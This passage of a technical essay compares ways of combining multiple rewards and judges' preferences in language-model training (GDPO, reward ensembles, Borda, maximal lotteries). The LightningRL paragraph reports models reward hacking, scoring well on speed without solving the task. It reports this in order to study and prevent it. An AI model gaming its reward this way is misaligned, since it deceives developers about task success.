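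This distortion affects a training signal, not a final choice. The model writes many groups of answers, and *c* becomes rarer because its advantage is strongly negative. In a group that contains only copies of *a* and *b*, the two rewards have equal standard deviations, and GDPO favours *a* again. The distortion in this example therefore corrects itself as long as the model still sometimes writes *a*. It would last on prompts so hard that the model keeps producing answers like *c*.

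### GDPO in practice

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on calling software tools, competition mathematics and programming. The mathematics and programming tasks also rewarded answers of at most 4,000 tokens, and one version of the programming task rewarded code that ran without errors. The table shows some of the results.

| Task and model | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 30.2% accurate, 76.3% in the right format | 32.8% accurate, 80.7% in the right format |
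| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 23.1% accurate, 10.8% too long | 29.4% accurate, 6.5% too long |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 7B | 50.2% accurate, 2.1% too long | 53.1% accurate, 0.2% too long |
| TACO programming, DeepSeek-R1 7B, three rewards | 44.4% of tests passed, 14.7% too long, 30.0% with bugs | 45.1% of tests passed, 10.6% too long, 28.0% with bugs |

GDPO did better on most measures, though GRPO was slightly more accurate on a few mathematics benchmarks. Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, a change that would let a lead of two tests count for more than a lead of one. In the tool-calling task, the model trained this way never learned the format.

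Later comparisons found smaller gains. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*, found that GDPO was more accurate than GRPO at writing database queries, by 2.0 points with a small model and 0.6 points with a larger one. It gained 0.3 points or less on following instructions, and the difference on tool calling ranged from a gain of 2.3 points to a loss of 0.5. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, found an average gain of about 2% on questions about images.

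Separate normalisation therefore seems to help a little overall, despite any harm from the reversals. But switching from GRPO to GDPO changes the relative units of the rewards as well as making them depend on the group, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the menu. A better test would compare GDPO with a version that divides each reward by a broad scale, such as a single standard deviation for the whole batch.

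Some indirect evidence suggests that the effect is modest. Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and only the last setting clearly changed how often answers ran too long. Adding *c* in the example changes the relative weight of the two rewards by a factor of 3.6, which is close to that fourfold cut, but only in groups that contain an answer like *c*. Such groups may also become uncommon during training. A reward that is the same for every answer in a group has no influence there, so a reversal requires at least two rewards to vary. In Zhai and colleagues' tool-calling runs, correctness varied in 61% of groups during the first ten steps and in only about 10% later.

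In *LightningRL*, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models that can write several tokens at once, with one reward for accuracy and another for speed. When all the answers in a group are wrong, the accuracy reward has no influence and only speed distinguishes the answers. Hu and colleagues say that this often leads to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without doing the task. They therefore discard such groups, along with groups whose answers are all about equally fast. Without this filtering, training was slower and eventually collapsed. They removed both filters together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the all-wrong groups.

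One correct answer in the group only partly solves the problem. In a group of 32, the size Hu and colleagues used, a single correct answer gets an accuracy advantage of about 5.5, and each wrong one gets about −0.18. A wrong answer that is one standard deviation faster than average still has a total advantage of about 0.8, so training continues to reward it.

The group also determines how heavily the method penalises a rare fault. In a group of 16, the gap between passing and failing a test is 4.0 after normalisation if one answer fails, but only 1.9 if half of them do. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregiving, counts this as a strength of GDPO, because a signal that varies little, such as one for safety violations, still has influence. It also lists a limitation, which is that GDPO treats safety as just one of five rewards. Both points seem right.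 If one answer in 16 is unsafe, its safety advantage is −3.75, but its total is still positive, at 0.25, if it is one standard deviation above average on each of the other four rewards. If half the answers are unsafe, the safety advantage of each unsafe answer is only about −0.97. Safety therefore counts for less when the model is often unsafe, which a developer is unlikely to want.

With continuous rewards, the opposite worry is that normalisation will exaggerate small differences. Ye and colleagues apply GDPO to scores for image captions, including one for fluency. If a group had only two captions, with fluency scores of 0.80 and 0.81, normalisation would move those scores as far apart as scores of 0 and 1. Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, and Chen and colleagues rely on it to steady a reward that is nearly the same for every answer. However, the constant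 helps only when the spread of scores is about as small as the constant itself.

Several methods built on GDPO followed in 2026, including DVAO, SAW, GD²PO and RVPO. According to Zhai and colleagues, most of them adjust each reward's weight according to its variance within the group, the stage of training or conflicts between rewards. In their database task, adding SAW to GDPO lowered average accuracy from 67.3% to 65.9% with the smaller model but raised it from 71.6% to 72.2% with the larger one. Their own method keeps GDPO's normalisation but concentrates each reward's advantage on the relevant tokens, so that a formatting error counts less against a correct query. It reached 68.6% with the smaller model and 73.2% with the larger one. *CorrGRPO* (2026) proposes a different final step for GDPO, which multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same factor and so cannot change which of two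 answers training favours. Neither Zhai and colleagues' method nor the *CorrGRPO* step removes the menu-dependence.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers may also combine several reward models meant to measure the same thing, like the ten that gave such different scores to an answer about Superman. The simplest rule averages their scores. More cautious rules use the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement, so that an answer gets little credit if only one model rates it highly.

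Most reward models learn from comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model. If a reward model gives answers *y* and *z* the scores *r*(*y*) and *r*(*z*), the probability that a judge prefers *y* is

σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)), where σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)).

A lead of one point always means that about 73% of judges prefer the higher-scoring answer, so the scores have a fixed unit. Their zero point is arbitrary, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt changes none of its predictions.

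Such a constant can change the choice under the cautious rules, as it did under maximin on the trolley grid, but not under the average. The table shows the effect of subtracting 3 from both of model 2's scores.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *y* | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| *z* | 0 | 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| *y*, after subtracting 3 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| *z*, after subtracting 3 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |

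Answer *y* has a higher average than *z* both before and after the subtraction, but its lowest score is higher than *z*'s before the subtraction and lower afterwards. With two models, the average minus one standard deviation equals the lowest score, so ranking by that rule reverses too. After the subtraction, model 2's score is the lower of the two for each answer, so only model 2's scores determine the ranking under these rules.

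Subtracting each model's average over the sampled answers removes the arbitrary constants but makes the rule menu-dependent. In this example, *y* then wins. Suppose the group gains an answer *x*, which model 1 scores at −4 and model 2 at 1.5. Model 1's average falls from 1 to −0.67, while model 2's stays at 1.5. The lowest scores after subtraction become −0.5 for *y* and 0.5 for *z*, so *z* wins. Subtracting the score of one fixed reference answer avoids both problems, but the developer must then choose the reference, much as the designers of the lava-avoiding robot had to choose a baseline.

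### One reward from conflicting judgements

A single reward model already combines the views of everyone whose comparisons it learned from. Developers think of the training as estimation, not voting, so the rule for combining those views is not obvious. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) sets out a theorem that identifies it. If data is unlimited and the reward model is free to give each answer any score, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores rank the answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers it to an answer drawn at random from those sampled for comparison.

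The proof is short.

1. At the best fit, a tiny change in *r*(*y*) can't improve the likelihood. Setting the derivative to zero gives an equation for each answer *y*: the average over sampled answers *z* of σ(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)) equals the average over *z* of the true probability that a judge prefers *y* to *z*. The right side is the Borda score of *y*.
2. Let *f*(*t*) be the average over *z* of σ(*t* − *r*(*z*)). This is the same function for every answer, and it always increases with *t*.
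3. The first step says that the Borda score of *y* is *f*(*r*(*y*)). A higher Borda score therefore always goes with a higher reward.

The Borda score measures how often an answer is preferred to the sampled answers, so the ranking depends on which answers were sampled. This dependence arises when no single set of Bradley–Terry scores fits the judges' choices exactly, which is common when judges disagree. If one set did fit exactly, it would be the best fit for any sample, and sampling would affect only the precision of the estimates.

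Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If the comparisons include only red and blue, blue wins by three to two. If green is included, red wins seven comparisons (five against green and two against blue), blue wins six and green wins two. The best-fitting rewards are then about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. These rewards imply that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but only 40% do.

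Maura-Rivero and colleagues reproduced this with a small language model, Gemma 2 2B. They generated 2,048 comparisons from such a population, trained a reward model on them, and used the reward model to train another copy of Gemma to name a colour. The trained model nearly always answered blue when the data left out green, and nearly always answered red when the data included it. The experiment confirms that the theorem describes real training in a simple case, but because the population was synthetic and the prompt never changed, it doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary data.

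One can defend the switch to red on the grounds that nobody here ranks it last, since Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule favours widely acceptable answers over those that a narrow majority likes best. But this defence treats green's position as evidence of how strongly people dislike blue. Everyone ranks green immediately below red, as they would if it were a slightly worse shade of the same colour. In that case, the two people who put green between red and blue have not shown that they dislike blue strongly.

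A real reward model cannot set each answer's score freely, because one network must score every answer to every prompt. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and others that this constraint can violate even the Pareto condition. A reward that is a weighted sum of fixed features may rank *z* above *y* even though every judge prefers *y*. Developers also often replace a split vote with the majority's verdict before training. This turns the Borda rule into the Copeland rule, which counts how many other answers each one beats. In the colour example, blue then wins with or without green, but each answer's count still depends on which other answers someone sampled.

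### Near-duplicate answers

Near-copies are much more common among sampled answers than among candidates in an election, because a language model tends to repeat the same few ideas in slightly different words. These near-copies can change which answer gets the higher reward. Suppose judges compare descriptions of Paris that focus on food, art or romance. Romance beats food by 80% to 20%, art beats food by 60% to 40%, and art beats romance by 55% to 45%. With one description of each kind, romance wins 62.5% of its comparisons on average and art wins 57.5%. If the model adds three paraphrases of the romantic description, and judges are indifferent among all four, romance falls to 55% and art to 56%, so art gets the higher reward because the model wrote about romance more often.

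In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) require a learning method to be robust to approximate clones. If someone adds an answer close enough to an existing one, the two should get nearly the same reward, and the rewards of all existing answers should barely change. They prove that the standard method, which fits Bradley–Terry scores with a small penalty on large rewards, does not meet this requirement.

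Procaccia and colleagues' remedy is to give each answer a weight and multiply each comparison by the weights of its two answers. An answer's weight is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other sampled answer. In their illustration the space is a square, and answers at three of its corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. With a fourth answer close to the last of these corners, the two answers there have weights of 0.025 and 0.395, while the other weights fall only to 0.34 and 0.24. The researchers prove that the weighted method is robust if judges' rewards change smoothly from one answer to the next.

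Procaccia and colleagues tested the weighted method on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of judge, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When the researchers added near-copies to the data, the topic that the standard method rewarded most changed from romance to art. The weighted method gave each topic roughly the same reward as before. The researchers designed the example to illustrate the problem, and they say it doesn't show how common such near-copies are or how much they matter in practice.

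Calculating the weights requires a measure of distance between texts. Procaccia and colleagues used embeddings, lists of numbers that a network assigns to texts so that similar texts lie close together. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen embedding and space. The developer therefore no longer has to find duplicates, but does have to decide which answers are close. Designers who shared one option's weight among its copies faced the same decision.

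The smoothness assumption also excludes some cases that look like near-duplicates. Suppose green is a slightly worse shade of red, and the two share the weight that red had alone. Everyone prefers red to green, so if an answer's comparison with itself counts as a tie, red's weighted average is 0.575 against 0.55 for blue, and red still wins. The same could happen with two texts that differ only by a typing error, since nearly everyone would choose the clean one.

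### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which works directly from pairwise comparisons. The margin of *y* over *z* is the share of people who prefer *y* minus the share who prefer *z*. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the answers so that, if we draw one answer from it and another from any other lottery, the average margin of the first over the second is never negative. Such a lottery always exists because it is an equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each name an answer and the margin is the payoff. If one answer beats every other by a majority, the lottery gives it a probability of one.

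Blue beats both red and green by three to two, so the lottery chooses blue whether or not green is available. In the Gemma experiment, a copy trained by a method that approximates the maximal lottery gave blue a probability close to one in both cases. The method is a form of Nash learning from human feedback, in which a model learns by competing against versions of itself to produce answers people prefer. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also tried a population whose majority preferences form a cycle among the three colours. The lottery-based model gave each colour about a third of the time, whereas the standard method settled on a single colour, green in that run, although the preferences didn't favour it over the others.

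By definition, a maximal lottery remains maximal when an option is added, as long as the new option doesn't beat it on average. An option that does beat it can raise the probability of an existing option. In the cyclic population, red beats blue by two to one, so without green the lottery always picks red. Adding green, which beats red but loses to blue, raises blue's probability from zero to one third. Green is not an irrelevant alternative here, since it also gets a third.

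Exact duplicates don't change the lottery, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates can, however close they are. Suppose one answer beats all the others and someone adds a paraphrase that also beats them. If 50.1% of people prefer the paraphrase to the original, all the probability moves to the paraphrase. This matters little when the two answers mean the same thing. It could matter more near a tie, because a paraphrase with a tiny advantage over a rival answer can determine whether the rival gets all the probability or none.

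A more serious drawback is that the lottery follows majorities, however slight their preferences. In Pearce's example, it would give four children an extra toy instead of curing the fifth. The example overstates the problem if people choose more consistently when they care more, because vote shares then carry some information about how strongly people care. Halpern and colleagues report a worst-case analysis by Gölz and others under that assumption. Each person's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the probability of choosing *y* over *z* is σ(*η* × the difference in reward). With one comparison per person, every rule can do worse than the best available average reward by a factor of about *η*/2 when *η* is large. Maximal lotteries achieve that bound. The standard method's worst-case factor is at least about *η*, and may grow as fast as *η*².

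### Choosing from more than two answers

The Bradley–Terry model is the two-option case of the multinomial logit model, so it assumes Luce's condition, that the ratio between two options' probabilities is the same on every menu. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences over text can't satisfy this condition, because almost any text can be reworded without changing its meaning. Adding "feline" to a choice between "dog" and "cat" should not make "dog" less likely, but under Luce's condition it does, because "dog" and "cat" must lose probability in the same proportion.

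Xu and colleagues say the error does little harm when judges only compare pairs, but it matters when they pick a favourite from a longer list. Suppose 60% of people like one kind of answer and 40% like another, and each list has two answers of the first kind and one of the second. The first two answers get 30% of the choices each and the third gets 40%. A model that assumes Luce's condition must score the third answer higher than either of the others, by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. With one answer of each kind, it would correctly favour the first. In general, if a share *p* of people likes the first kind and each list has *n* answers of that kind and one of the other, the less popular kind scores higher whenever *n* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*).

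If a model already tends to write the more popular kind of answer, it will fill the lists with answers of that kind. Those answers will split the vote between them, so the reward model will learn to prefer the other kind.

Xu and colleagues tested this with the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 usually gave short answers and GPT-4 gave more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the judges, who wanted an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one otherwise, and who chose GPT-4's answer in about 70% of cases. When each training question had one answer from each model, the reward model predicted the preferred answer about 70% of the time. When each had three answers from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, its accuracy fell below 50% because it scored GPT-3.5's answers higher. The formula predicts this, since 0.7/0.3 is about 2.3, which is less than the three GPT-4 answers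 for each GPT-3.5 answer. The judges were simulated and the published test used only one question, although Xu and colleagues say that other questions gave similar results.

Some training methods have the problem even with pairs. Inclusive learning, which tries to make a model's answers reflect the variety of people's preferences, sets a text's reward to the log of the probability that the model writes it. In the 60–40 example, if there are ten possible texts of each kind, the model writes the popular kind 60% of the time, as intended. If there are 100 texts of the less popular kind, the popular kind's share falls to 13%, because each added text gets its own share of the probability. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, since there are more ways to word them.

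They left better algorithms to later work. The weighted likelihood and the lottery-based methods deal with related faults in pairwise data, and Halpern and colleagues describe other work that collects more information from judges. Two comparisons from each person, rather than one, can reveal how many people hold each set of preferences, if those preferences have a simple enough structure. Cherapanamjeri and others reach a similar result for data in which people choose the best of three answers. Longer lists therefore cause errors in methods that assume Luce's condition, but they can provide more information than pairs when a method drops that assumption.
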